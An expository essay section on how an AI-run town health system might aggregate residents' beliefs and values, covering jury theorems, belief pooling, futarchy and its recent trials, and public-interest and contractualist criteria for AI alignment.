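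Critch and Russell also assume that the people involved know one another's beliefs and still don't want to revise their own. They call this assumption critical. It fits two parties who have argued at length and still disagree better than it fits a town where most residents have never heard the other side's reasons.

### What a headcount is worth

The starting weights of 0.6 and 0.4 treat each resident's opinion as equally good evidence. The classic argument for relying on how many people hold a view is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If voters judge independently and each has the same chance, above 50%, of picking the correct option, then the chance that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches 100%.

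With p = 0.6, all three members of a group are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time, rising to about 68% with five members.

By the same arithmetic, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right when p is below one half. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because of a common misconception, the majority is right 35% of the time in a group of three and about 2% of the time in a group of 101.

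Shared errors weaken the result even when every voter is fairly competent. Suppose three of the five voters have read the same study, which has a 60% chance of being right, and vote as it recommends. They always outvote the other two, so the group is right 60% of the time instead of 68%. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, warns that discussion can have this effect too. If one piece of information spreads easily and the rest does not, it can outweigh everything else people know. If discussion gives everyone all the information, any one voter could decide as well as the whole group.

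The town's sixty-forty vote could therefore be strong evidence for M1 or no evidence either way. If the odds started even and all hundred residents judged independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, every vote for M1 would multiply the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and every vote for M2 would divide them by 1.5. The twenty extra votes would put the odds at about 3,300 to 1, and the town should choose A without waiting for a pilot. A four-vote margin would have been enough. But if the sixty had all taken M1 from one study, and the forty had taken M2 from another that was just as reliable, the two studies would cancel out, the odds would stay even, and B would be the better choice. To set the weights sensibly, a designer has to find out where the residents got their beliefs.

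The jury theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists and that all the voters are trying to find it. Strnad calls the first assumption a substantial limitation and notes that philosophers dispute whether political and moral decisions have correct answers. A town with a purely factual dispute meets both conditions, but a town where some residents are voting against inspections does not.

### Averaging before or after the evidence

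Residents need not be certain of one model. If they give each model a probability, belief pooling can combine the numbers directly. *Linear pooling* takes a weighted average, p(M) = Σ_i w_i p_i(M). *Geometric pooling* multiplies the probabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

p(M) ∝ Π_i p_i(M)^(w_i)

The two rules respond differently to new evidence. Suppose two forecasters have equal weight, and one gives M1 a probability of 80% while the other gives it 20%. Both rules put the pooled probability at 50%. The pilot study then produces a result that both forecasters agree was five times likelier under M1.

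If the town pools the forecasts linearly and then updates, the probability rises from 50% to 83%. If each forecaster updates first, they reach 95% and 56%, which average 75%. A is the better choice only above about 82%, so the town would adopt A in the first case and B in the second, even though the forecasters and the evidence are the same.

Geometric pooling gives M1 a probability of 83% whether the forecasters pool before or after updating on the evidence. With two models, it takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds. Their odds on M1 start at 4 to 1 and 1 to 4, so the mean is 1 to 1. The evidence multiplies each forecaster's odds by five, which also multiplies the mean by five, giving 5 to 1, or 83%.

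Linear pooling can achieve the same consistency if the weights change too. Suppose the pilot's result had a probability of 50% under M1 and 10% under M2. The first forecaster's beliefs then implied a probability of 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42% for the result, and the second's implied 18%. Critch and Russell's rule changes their weights from one half each to 0.7 and 0.3, so the weighted average of their updated probabilities for M1, 95% and 56%, is 83%.

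Under geometric pooling, anyone with a positive weight who gives a model zero probability rules it out for the whole group. In the original town, where sixty residents are certain of M1 and forty of M2, each side vetoes the other's model and the rule returns no answer. Linear pooling with changing weights is therefore more practical for a community with dogmatic members. Geometric pooling is more attractive when everyone gives nonzero probability to the same models and will see the same new evidence.

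### Agreement for different reasons

Both pooling rules respect unanimous forecasts, so if everyone gives an event a probability of 10%, the pool does too. The literature on spurious unanimity gives reasons to doubt this seemingly obvious requirement, although most of it concerns agreement about what to do.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) imagines a poor country with old crafts and a peaceful way of life. All its people want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some want it because they expect foreign goods and techniques to replace the old ways. The others want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave the old ways intact. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people agree. Mongin argues that their agreement gives the organisation no reason to pay. In his view, a bare preference is not a reason,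 so a reason could come only from the people's own reasons, and those conflict. As with the duel, this does not mean that the organisation should refuse.

Suppose one person thinks an event is likelier than not and prefers outcome c to c′, while another thinks the event is unlikely and prefers c′ to c. Both will prefer an option that gives c if the event happens and c′ if it doesn't to one that does the reverse. Mongin shows that in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, this kind of agreement arises whenever two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite order.

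If a social planner must respect every unanimous preference and also have a single utility function and a single set of probabilities, the usual result is a form of dictatorship, in which the planner copies one individual's probabilities or one individual's utilities. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that the difficulty remains even if the planner's preferences can accommodate people's beliefs more flexibly.

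Gilboa and colleagues avoid the dictatorship by requiring the planner to respect unanimous indifference between options only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the options' outcomes. They prove that a planner meets this condition exactly when its utility function is a linear combination of the individuals' utility functions and its probabilities are a linear combination of theirs. In their example of two duellists who each expect to win, a planner that weights the men equally gives each a 50% chance of winning. Each man's expected utility is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, so the planner prefers to call off the duel, although both men want to fight.

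Most of this problem goes away when ends are shared. In the duel and bridge examples, a disagreement about values cancels out a disagreement about facts, but residents of a town with one utility function disagree only about facts. If each resident's beliefs imply that one method will avert more deaths in expectation than another, every weighted average of those beliefs implies the same, so linear pooling can never overrule their unanimous judgment. Gilboa and colleagues themselves consider unanimity more convincing when people have identical tastes.

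People who share ends may still be poorly informed when they agree on a policy. Suppose half the residents are certain that an illness spreads through water and half that it spreads through air. Everyone supports a programme that would work in either case but do harm in any other. An outsider who sees that each half is certain the other is wrong might conclude that neither knows much about the illness. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) discusses an option with this structure, which gains 1 in two possible states of the world and loses 2 in a third. The experts favour it, but a decision maker who doubts their overall expertise prefers to do nothing. The paper finds it more reasonable to follow unanimous experts when the decision maker trusts them more.

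Mongin's other example is more damaging, because nobody in it is mistaken. Suppose one in ten balls in an urn is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball answers 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both people answer 10%, any average of their answers is also 10%. But the observer knows how the draws worked and can infer that both people drew white, so the number is certain to be even.

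The two people have no conflict of interest, started with the same information, and reasoned correctly. The pooled forecast is wrong because each answer reflects private evidence that the other lacks. If they told each other their forecasts, both would work out what had happened and change their answers to 100%. A designer who collects only the residents' final probabilities can make the same error, and may do better to collect the evidence behind them or let people revise after hearing one another. Pivato and Tchouante raise a similar objection to Gilboa and colleagues' condition, which can require the planner to follow a preference that everyone would give up after sharing what they know. They add that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition would already know enough to combine their private information.

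Some of this information may be available without asking for reasons. *Spurious unanimity revisited* accepts that people's preferences between two options don't provide enough information, but argues that their preferences over a wider range of options may. For example, if the town's residents also had to choose between bets on the result of the pilot study, their choices would show how strongly each believed M1.

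### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

The best-known proposal for a government that separates ends from means relies on betting. The economist Robin Hanson described markets for advising decisions in 1999, and soon afterwards gave the name *futarchy* to a form of government that would use them. In *Futarchy*, Hanson proposes that people continue to choose their goals democratically and use betting markets to decide how to reach them.

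Voters elect representatives, who define a measure of national welfare. When someone proposes a policy, traders bet on what welfare will be if the government adopts it and, separately, on what welfare will be if the government does not. If market prices clearly imply that welfare will be higher with the policy than without it, the policy becomes law. The representatives later measure welfare, and the bets whose condition was met pay out based on the result. Traders get their money back on the other bets.

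The town council might offer shares that pay $1 for each death averted. If the traders together gave M1 a probability of 60%, shares conditional on method A would trade at about $6 and shares conditional on method B at about $8.40, so the town would adopt B. After the pilot study, the prices would move to about $8.80 for A and $8.10 for B, so the town would adopt A.

In futarchy, only predictions that people will back with money count. Hanson does not want to put experts directly in charge, because they might pursue their own interests and would soon stop being the relevant experts. In a market, people who know they lack expertise have a reason to stay out, and those who overrate themselves eventually lose their money. Successful forecasters can afford to bet more next time, which is a rough counterpart to Critch and Russell's changing weights. But rich traders start with more influence,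 regardless of how much they know.

Hanson's evidence for markets includes racetrack odds that improved on expert predictions, orange juice futures that improved on government weather forecasts, and internal markets at Hewlett Packard that consistently beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales. More recently, Federal Reserve researchers found that prediction markets had significantly smaller errors than Bloomberg's survey of forecasters for headline consumer price inflation. According to *Federal Reserve Researchers Find Prediction Markets Deliver Forecasting Value*, a summary of the paper by the law firm Katten, the two did about equally well on core inflation and unemployment. In all of these cases, traders were forecasting something that the market price did not determine.

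### Correlation, cause and called-off bets

A council choosing between policies needs to know what each policy would *cause*. A conditional bet instead gives the traders' estimate of welfare in the situations where the council adopts the policy, and those situations may differ in other ways. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, gives the example of a market on Tesla's share price if the company fires Elon Musk. Suppose traders think a new chief executive would be slightly better, but have heard rumours that the chair of the board hates Musk. If the board fired him, that would suggest the rumours were true and that the chair might damage Tesla to hurt him. The price conditional on firing Musk would therefore be low even though firing him would help. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) gives another example, in which Hillary Clinton's election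 predicts a nuclear attack only because Kim Jong-Un staying in power would make both more likely.

Letting the market decide removes the chair's motives, but Dynomight argues that the prices can still mislead. Suppose there are two coins, and the organiser will flip whichever has the higher-priced contract. That coin's contract pays $1 if it lands heads, and buyers of the other contract get their money back. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is the better choice. But if other traders are likely to discover which kind of coin B is, a contract on B is worth much more than 59 cents. If B always lands heads, the contract's price will rise, the organiser will flip B and the buyer will win. If B always lands tails, the price will fall and the buyer will get a refund.

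According to a theorem in the same post, changing the payouts cannot make everyone bid their true estimate as long as the contract refunds traders at low prices. Two traders may agree about what happens when the price is high enough for the bet to stand, but disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Their overall estimates then differ, but they expect the same payments from any contract with such refunds, so they will pay the same for it.

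Bolton Bailey turned the two coins into a real market and revealed the nature of coin B a day before trading closed. Until then, traders had bid B far above A. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that these prices were biased, but attributes the bias to new information appearing after traders set a price and before someone makes the decision. His remedy is to announce the decision's timing just beforehand and to let people with inside knowledge trade, so that the final prices reflect everything the decision will depend on. In Bailey's market, the closing prices reflected the coins' real chances. For a government that doesn't know when it will want to decide, Hanson suggests opening a market before each possible date, with waiting as one of the options.

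This answers the coin example and means that the flaw depends on how the market is designed. It also restricts the government a good deal. The town's council would have to decide as soon as trading closed and could not withhold any information that affects its choice. Hanson's earlier post *Decision Selection Bias* grants that decision markets estimate outcomes conditional on a decision, and that selection can make these differ from the outcomes the decision would cause.

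Another solution is to decide partly at random, since a policy picked by lottery carries no hidden information. The town might follow the market 95% of the time and otherwise adopt the method with the lower price. At prices of $6 and $8.40, this would avert an average of 0.05 × 2.4 = 0.12 fewer deaths per decision, a small difference but hard to defend to the families concerned. Randomness may also be useful for another reason. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes Othman and Sandholm's result that in some decision markets a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing the worse option to win, and cites later work by Yiling Chen on the need to randomise.

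### Trials in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent trial took place at Optimism, a blockchain organisation that awards grants in its own token, OP. Between March and June 2025, forecasters traded with play money on 22 projects, predicting how much each project's deposits on Optimism's family of blockchains would grow over 84 days if it received 100,000 OP. The five projects with the highest forecasts won grants. Optimism's Grants Council separately chose five projects from the same list.

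Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* counts 430 forecasters after 4,122 suspected bots were removed. The market and the council each picked five projects, two of which were the same. Deposits in the market's five grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's, mainly because of one project that the council had ranked sixth, one point below its cutoff. The market's picks included the two best performers and the worst, and its forecasts were about $200 million too high in total. Optimism suggests that play money gave people no reason to avoid inflated predictions, and that some may have traded to influence who got the grants. A commenter from the council's side objected that the council was a poor comparison group because its members had seen little more than a list of names. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual process.

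A later comparison addresses the causal objection. The projects ranked fifth and sixth had almost identical forecasts, but only the fifth received a grant, so comparing projects on either side of the cutoff should show the effect of the money. In Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, funded projects at first appeared to grow faster, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for each project's earlier growth. The market may have picked projects that would have grown anyway. The design encouraged this because forecasters estimated only how much each project would grow with a grant. Hanson's rule would have compared that with its growth without one. Only five of the 22 projects were funded, so the data cannot rule out a real effect.

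A smaller experiment by the online arbitration project Kleros used markets to choose films for its co-founder, Clément Lesaege, to watch and rate. Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* reports that four of the five films received scores between 23 and 37. The market forecast a score of 61 for the fifth, *Demolition Man*, and Lesaege gave it 76. It was the only film he had picked himself. Kleros notes that people tend to watch films they expect to enjoy. A forecast of how much Lesaege would like a film if he chose it is therefore a poor guide to how much he would like it if a market chose it.

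Organisations have kept adopting the method without waiting for clearer results. Uniswap Foundation's *Futarchy Meets Governance* announced a parallel trial with real money, and Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes a plan to choose student research projects with conditional markets. By October 2026, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 online organisations, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*. That is small compared with public budgets, and most of what a town would want to know about its health system is harder to measure than deposits.

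### Who defines the measure

Futarchy also assumes that a community can write down its values first and leave everything else to forecasters. Hanson thinks that GDP may already be a good enough measure of welfare, and that representatives could improve it by adding happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* lists the difficulty of defining a welfare measure among the standard objections to futarchy, along with manipulation and rule by the rich.

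Even Optimism's measure, a change in dollars between two dates, confused people. Forecasters ranked the project Rocket Pool first and predicted growth of $59 million, and the council ranked it second, but its deposits under the official definition stayed at zero. Some participants apparently thought the measure included Rocket Pool's token when people deposited it in other projects. *Prediction Laundering* (2026), a study of the betting platform Polymarket, argues that a market's percentage looks neutral only because it hides disputes like these. The platform's design and rules influence whose beliefs count, and people who later quote the percentage see none of the arguments behind it.

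Markets may need human judgement at other points too. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* considers organisations that measure success by the price of their own token. It describes ways a proposer can raise the price conditional on a proposal without creating matching value for the token's holders, and concludes that a robust system still needs reviewers. The reviewers' opinions about which proposals are legitimate then affect the outcome before anyone places a bet.

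For the town, the hardest part would be people's objections to the methods themselves. After the pilot study, A is expected to avert 8.8 deaths and B 8.1. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, forty of the hundred residents each mind A's inspections as much as three deaths. If the council's measure counts only deaths, the town adopts A. If it also subtracts the average resentment per resident, A falls by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to 7.6, and the town adopts B. Even if the traders agreed on every forecast, the decision would still depend on whether the council counted the inspections and how much weight it gave them.

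## Public-interest criteria that do not add up preferences

A system that adds up preferences weighs residents' resentment of inspections against the lives those inspections save. An older tradition in political philosophy holds that a public body should act only on the interests its members share.

### Rousseau's general will

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau contrasts the *will of all*, which is "no more than a sum of particular wills", with the *general will*, which considers only the common interest. He writes that the general will is what remains once the pluses and minuses of private interests have cancelled out.

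The British philosopher Brian Barry makes this image concrete in *The Public Interest* (1964). He imagines an industry with £1 million for wage increases and a hundred unions of a thousand members each. Each union wants the whole sum for its own members, or £1,000 a head, so together the unions claim £100 million. Those claims are the will of all. If the unions have to agree, they may settle on an equal split of £10 a head, which is nobody's first choice but benefits every employee in the same way. Barry reads the general will as a single policy that is equally in the interest of every member of a group.

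Rousseau concludes that laws must apply to everyone. People who vote for a burdensome law then bear it themselves, so they have no reason to make it heavier than necessary. The sovereign people may not "lay more charges on one subject than on another". They may create a privilege by law, but they may not choose who gets it, because a decision about particular people is not general. His principle therefore suits the general rules in an AI system's objective better than the individual decisions the system makes under them.

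Citizens in this position can still disagree, but Barry says that their disagreements are conflicts of opinion rather than interest, because each is trying to work out which policy would be best for people in the same situation. These disagreements have a right answer, and everyone gains if the majority finds it. This is a community that agrees on ends and disagrees on means. Rousseau expected it to make good decisions if citizens were well informed and did not form factions. *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989) revisits this claim together with Condorcet's jury theorem.

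Few communities meet Rousseau's requirements of a small state, public-spirited citizens and rough economic equality. Barry notes that even in such a community, only a few questions have answers that affect everyone in the same way.

### Interests people share as members of the public

Barry wanted an account of the public interest that would work in a large modern state, and began by defining an interest. A policy is in someone's interest if it increases their opportunities to get what they want, whatever that may be. People know what they want, but they can be wrong about what a policy will do. In 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt told Americans to judge the economic recovery by whether they were better off than the year before. Barry thinks people can judge this for themselves even if their opinions about deficit spending are worthless. By this definition, a resident who wants fewer deaths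 but votes for the less effective method is mistaken about their own interest.

People also have different interests in different roles. If a tribunal forces a journalist to name a source, she may lose as a journalist, but she gains from national security along with everyone else. For Barry, a policy is in the public interest if it is in each person's interest *as a member of the public*, even if some people lose more in another role than they gain as members of the public. Pettit (2004) draws on Barry in *The common good* to argue that the common good cannot plausibly mean people's common *net* interests, which would take all their roles into account.

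The American philosopher Virginia Held objected in 1970 that Barry gives no role to net interests, which are exactly what people would base their claims on. *The Appeal to the Public Interest* (1973) offers a partial defence. If a government adopts many policies that are each in the public interest, different people will usually lose from different policies, and the losses should roughly balance out over time.

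Suppose the town adopts ten policies. Each is worth 2 to every resident as a member of the public, but leaves a tenth of the residents 5 worse off in some other role. If a different tenth loses each time, everyone gains 20 and loses 5, for a net gain of 15. If the same tenth loses every time, those residents gain 20 and lose 50, for a net loss of 30. The article makes an exception of this kind for policies whose benefits are proportional to wealth, because poorer people gain less each time and the inequality accumulates. A designer who relies on losses balancing out would need to record who lost from earlier decisions.

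### Rival conceptions of the common good

Virginia Held sorted theories of the public interest into three families. *Preponderance* theories define it as whatever the greater part of individual interests favours, and the summed-preference objective belongs to this family. *Common-interest* theories, such as Barry's, count only what is in everyone's interest. *Unitary* theories hold that a single scheme of values determines what is good for the community and for each member, so nobody can have a justified interest that conflicts with the public interest.

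People who agree to act on common interests may still mean different things by "common interests." Hussain and Kohn, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good*, distinguish communal from distributive conceptions. On a communal conception, citizens set aside their interests as members of a profession or district and consider only what they need as citizens. Similarly, a family whose house is on fire should save the house without regard to whose bedroom benefits most. A distributive conception starts from the competing claims of different groups and applies a principle for dividing benefits among them. The best-known such principle is John Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they make the worst-off group as well off as possible.

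The communal and distributive views can conflict in the town. Suppose a method saves more lives overall but closes the clinic in the poorest district. On a communal view, residents might treat the clinic's location as a sectional matter that they should set aside. On a distributive view, they would first have to consider how the closure affects the poorest residents. According to Hussain and Kohn, Rawls favoured common interests wherever they were enough to settle a question, as with public health and safety measures, and used the difference principle mainly for other questions.

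Both conceptions differ from an impartial concern for welfare because they start from the relationship between members of a community. A system that maximised welfare impartially would send the town's health budget abroad if the money could prevent more deaths there. A common-good theory gives the residents a special claim on a service they maintain together.

Philosophers of the common good also care about how people reach decisions. Hussain and Kohn describe a *private society*, whose members fill every public office competently but only because the private rewards are good. These philosophers think such a society falls short, because citizens owe one another a concern for their shared affairs as well as good results. By that standard, an AI system that always chose the right method would not be enough if residents left the town's health to it and stopped thinking about it themselves. Rousseau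 held that a people can hand over power but not its will. Tallent (2025), in *Rousseau’s “General Will” and AI*, argues that personalised services and private control of public debate already erode the general will, and proposes public participation in decisions about AI.

Conceptions of the common good can be *substantive*, naming the shared goods in advance, or *procedural*, defining the common good as the outcome of a suitable collective process. A developer can write a substantive conception directly into a system's objective, whereas a procedural one specifies only whom to involve and how. The public administration scholar Barry Bozeman combined the two. He defined the public interest by a community's long-run survival and well-being, but expected people to work out what these require in each case through open deliberation.

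### Standards for AI systems

Recent proposals for AI mostly replace a complete ranking of outcomes with standards that people can agree on. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that a system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role. It interprets reinforcement learning from human feedback in the same way. Annotators who compare two answers for harmlessness are judging how well each meets a standard, not which they would personally enjoy, so their choices are evidence about that standard. Adding up preferences can give a different result. If a developer asked users whether they would enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories, most might say yes, and the total would favour such a model. But a standard that also reflects legal and moral claims might give copyright holders a veto.

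On this account, a good general-purpose assistant does not assume it knows what its user wants, leaves hard personal choices to the user and refuses to harm others. The town's health system has a role more like a public official's, so its standards might include treating similar cases alike and giving reasons for its decisions.

The people affected would negotiate these standards. The paper calls its approach contractualist, after a family of theories that base moral or political principles on fair agreement. In T. M. Scanlon's version, a principle must be one that nobody could reasonably reject. Agreeing on a few rules should be easier than agreeing on how to compare everyone's preferences, and developers who would never build a system to serve all humanity impartially may still accept rules that benefit them. If people can't agree, the paper suggests using the terms they *would* agree to,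 or letting each group run its own system where this does little harm to others. Neither suggestion helps the town much, because it has one health system and its residents may dispute what they would agree to as much as they dispute the method.

Gabriel reaches a similar position by starting from moral disagreement. He argues that if developers can find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, they do not need to discover the true moral theory. Such principles could come from human rights or from a veil of ignorance, behind which people choose them without knowing their place in society. However, the veil does not rule out adding up preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that Harsanyi used a similar device to defend an equally weighted sum, arguing that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would want the highest average.

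Reaching real agreement takes time, and an AI system may have to act at once. Resource-rational contractualism, which Sydney Levine and colleagues proposed in 2025, would have systems approximate the agreement that the affected people would reach, using shortcuts that sacrifice some accuracy to save effort. A system might follow an established rule in a routine case and work through everyone's interests in an unusual one with high stakes. This makes contractualism more practical, but the system again has to predict what people would accept. A resident who never agreed to inspections may not accept a simulated resident's agreement as a substitute for their own.

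In another 2025 proposal, full-stack alignment, Joe Edelman and colleagues suggest aligning institutions and AI systems together, because a system can follow its operator's intentions perfectly and still do harm if the operator's goals conflict with other people's. For example, if the town paid a contractor for each inspection, a system that served the contractor well might order too many. They also want richer representations of values than utility functions or preference rankings, partly to separate what people value from passing impulses.

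A more procedural framework, which draws on Held, Bozeman and the American philosopher John Dewey, sets five conditions for AI in the public interest.

- Public justification. The developers must explain to citizens how the system serves a shared purpose and why it is better than the alternatives, including not using AI. Profit is not a sufficient reason.
- Equality. The system must not undermine equality or human rights. Equal treatment of different groups is not enough for this, since a system with no measurable bias can still shift power from the public to its operator.
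- Deliberation and co-design. The people affected must take part in the design, because no team of developers can determine the public interest by itself, however skilled or diverse it is.
- Technical safeguards. The system needs accurate data, privacy protection and security. An inaccurate system also loses its public justification, because it does not deliver the benefit that was supposed to outweigh its costs.
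- Openness to validation. Outsiders must be able to inspect the system and its results, and to reach someone who can change it or shut it down.

UNICEF's Project Connect, which locates schools in satellite images to help bring them internet access, does well on most of these conditions, whereas SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, fails most of them. Project Connect aims at equal access to education and publishes its data and tools. It is less clear whether people living near the schools have any real influence over it. The conditions concern how developers build and run a system more than what it should choose, so the town could satisfy all five and still not know whether to adopt method A or B.

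### Ruling out methods in the town

The system can choose methods by combining Rousseau's rule about equal charges with Barry's idea of a common interest. It first rejects any method that burdens some residents more than others. It then rejects any remaining method if an alternative is better for some residents and worse for none.

Suppose the council is considering four methods after the pilot study, and everyone accepts the same estimates. As before, A requires home inspections, B does not, and B′ is B with shorter clinic hours. Method C is a new version of A that closes the clinic in the district where forty of the hundred residents live and spends the savings on more thorough inspections.

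| Method | Burden on residents | Expected deaths averted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Inspections in every home | 8.8 | Remains |
| B | Nothing compulsory | 8.1 | Remains |
| B′ | As B, with shorter clinic hours | 7.6 | Rejected, because B is better for everyone |
| C | As A, with a longer journey for one district | 9.5 | Rejected, because the burden is unequal |

Neither rejection depends on the disputed models. Residents who believe M1 and those who believe M2 all expect B to avert more deaths than B′, and C's burden is unequal however well inspections work. So the criterion can exclude some methods before the town resolves its main factual dispute.

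This criterion does not rank A against B. A is forecast to avert 0.7 more deaths than B, but some residents would rather not have the inspectors that A requires in their homes, so neither method is at least as good as the other for everyone. If nobody minded the inspections, only the forecasts would matter and the system could choose A.

The criterion can also lead the council to redesign a method. Hussain and Kohn describe the political theorist Michael Walzer's view that a community should share the costs of dangerous work done on its behalf, for example by paying for miners' health care and early retirement. The town could similarly use part of C's savings to provide free transport to the nearest clinic. If this removed the extra burden and the revised plan averted 9.3 deaths, the plan would pass the first test and beat A. The council would then have to choose between the revised plan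 and B.

Whether a method passes depends on what counts as an equal burden. An inspection takes the same half hour in every home, but it is worse for someone who fears officials. A sum of preferences includes that difference, while a rule about formal charges ignores it. If the council required every resident to feel the same burden, almost no method would pass.

### Emptiness and hidden judgments

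Many critics doubt that the public interest means anything. *What Is the Public Interest?*, the editorial that introduced the American journal *The Public Interest*, reports that some political scientists would drop the phrase because they think there are only private interests. Glazer (2007), in *Realizing the public interest*, admits that thirty years of editing the journal left him less certain how to define the public interest.

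Barry replies that sceptics often make their case true by definition. If an interest is whatever a group is actively concerned about, people on opposite sides of a dispute can hardly have a common interest. But people ordinarily say that others have misjudged their interests, or that groups cooperate *because* they have a common interest, and neither remark would make sense on the sceptics' definition. Confused writing about a concept also doesn't show that people can't use it. Thakkar (2025), in *Common Good for APSA*, expects disagreement about the concept to continue, and quotes the political scientist Jane Mansbridge's view that its contested nature is part of the contested nature of politics.

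The objection that "the public interest" is an empty phrase is fair when a developer simply tells a language model to serve it, because the model would have to supply the meaning. The objection is less convincing against the two tests in the town, which exclude particular methods for reasons that residents can check.

However, a precise test can still hide the judgment of whoever sets it up. Barry concedes that nearly any policy looks like a common interest next to a bad enough alternative, so the choice of alternatives is crucial. If the council had never considered B, its shorter-hours version B′ would have stayed on the list. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a burden and who belongs to the public. Rousseau says that citizens give up only as much liberty as the community needs to control, but he makes the sovereign the sole judge of how much that is. *The Public Interest—Fact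 or Fraud?*, an essay in Reason magazine, raises a difficulty for claims that the common good can require sacrificing some people's private interests, since what is good for the public then seems to differ from what is good for some of its members. By comparison, a system that adds up preferences has weights that the town can publish and dispute.

### Paternalism

Rousseau wrote that a citizen who refuses to obey the general will may have to be "forced to be free". He also thought that the public often fails to see the good it wants and needs a wise legislator to guide it. In a definition that Glazer quotes, the journalist Walter Lippmann presumed the public interest to be what people would choose if they saw clearly. This carries a similar risk, because anyone who claims to see more clearly than other people can then claim to know what they really want. An AI system that forecasts better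 than any resident could plausibly make that claim.

Under Barry's definition of interests, someone making such a claim can tell residents that they are wrong about what a policy will do, but not that they ought to like its effects on them. If forty residents oppose A only because they think it useless, a system that adopts it after a convincing trial is giving them what they want. But if they object to the inspections themselves, better forecasts do not entitle the system to overrule them. The system can therefore defend its choice this way only if someone has asked residents separately what they expect the policy to do and what they object to about it.

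### When the criteria conflict

The public-interest tests left the town with A and B, and it still has to choose. A would save 0.7 more lives in expectation than B, but it requires inspections. Either choice implies something about the relative importance of lives and privacy, and after enough such choices an observer could estimate the weights. Critics conclude that a public-interest criterion only postpones the weighing. Barry recognized that political values can conflict, and his *Political Argument* (1965) gave the first precise analysis of the trade-offs between them.

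After examining the three families of theory, Held argued that people have to settle the public interest case by case, and that the idea makes sense only where a political system exists to decide between rival claims. On this view, the health system should return the choice between A and B to the residents. In Joshua Cohen's account, as Hussain and Kohn describe it, the residents must then give reasons that others, as equals, could accept. Nobody can support a method merely because it suits them or on the grounds that other people's interests matter less. The discussion may also turn up a better option, such as letting residents choose when an inspector visits.

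If residents still disagree, they will probably vote, which adds up their choices. But this does less damage than a vote on all four methods would, because the tests have already removed the methods that burden one group more than another. Even if the forty in the district with the clinic are outvoted, they will keep their clinic.

Another reply is that a partial ranking is enough. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that even one person may be unable to compare two options, so a complete ranking for a whole community may not exist. It suggests that AI systems might follow partial social preferences, an idea from Korinek and Balwit. The health system could refuse B′ and C, explain why, and leave the rest to the council.

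This works if someone is available to choose and waiting does little harm. A system that dispatches ambulances has to send its only free vehicle somewhere. If its designers leave two emergencies unranked, the choice will depend on an accident of the design, such as which call came first.

### The victims of not weighing

People who favour adding up can make the more fundamental complaint that refusing to weigh is also a choice, and one that harms people. When the criterion rejects C, the town falls back on methods that avert at least 0.7 fewer deaths than C would. Nobody can name the people who will die as a result, whereas the forty residents facing a longer journey are known and can come to the council meeting. A rule that protects these residents without counting the extra deaths is not neutral between the two groups.

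How bad this is depends on how much the forty mind the closure. Suppose each minds it as much as x deaths. Methods A and C both involve inspections, so resentment of the inspections doesn't affect the comparison. The hundred residents each gain 0.7 from C, a total of 70, and the forty lose a total of 40x.

| Burden x on each of the forty | What the forty prefer | Higher total |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | C | C |
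| Between 0.7 and 1.75 | A | C |
| Above 1.75 | A | A |

If x is below 0.7, everyone prefers C, including the people who lose their clinic, yet the rule forbids it. A defender of common interests can avoid this by letting people consent to bearing an extra burden. The real disagreement is over the middle range, where the forty would be better off with A but the total is higher with C.

Harsanyi's argument from the veil of ignorance supports C there. A resident who did not know where they would live would have a 40% chance of bearing the burden, and would accept C if 0.4x were less than 0.7. That means x must be below 1.75, the same limit as the sum gives. If the forty reject C, an aggregationist will suspect they do so only because they know which district they live in.

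It is also unclear whether contractualists can side with the forty. Someone who will die without C has a much stronger complaint than someone with a longer trip to the clinic, so it may be reasonable to reject a principle that forbids C. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes a similar comparison when it gives one person's severe illness more weight than another's inconvenience at wearing a mask. Contractualists who judge principles by the strongest individual complaint therefore weigh burdens too, but they compare people one at a time. This causes trouble if one method would save eight people and another would save nine different people. Each person has the same complaint about being left to die, so the comparison gives a tie, whereas aggregationists think the extra life should decide the matter.

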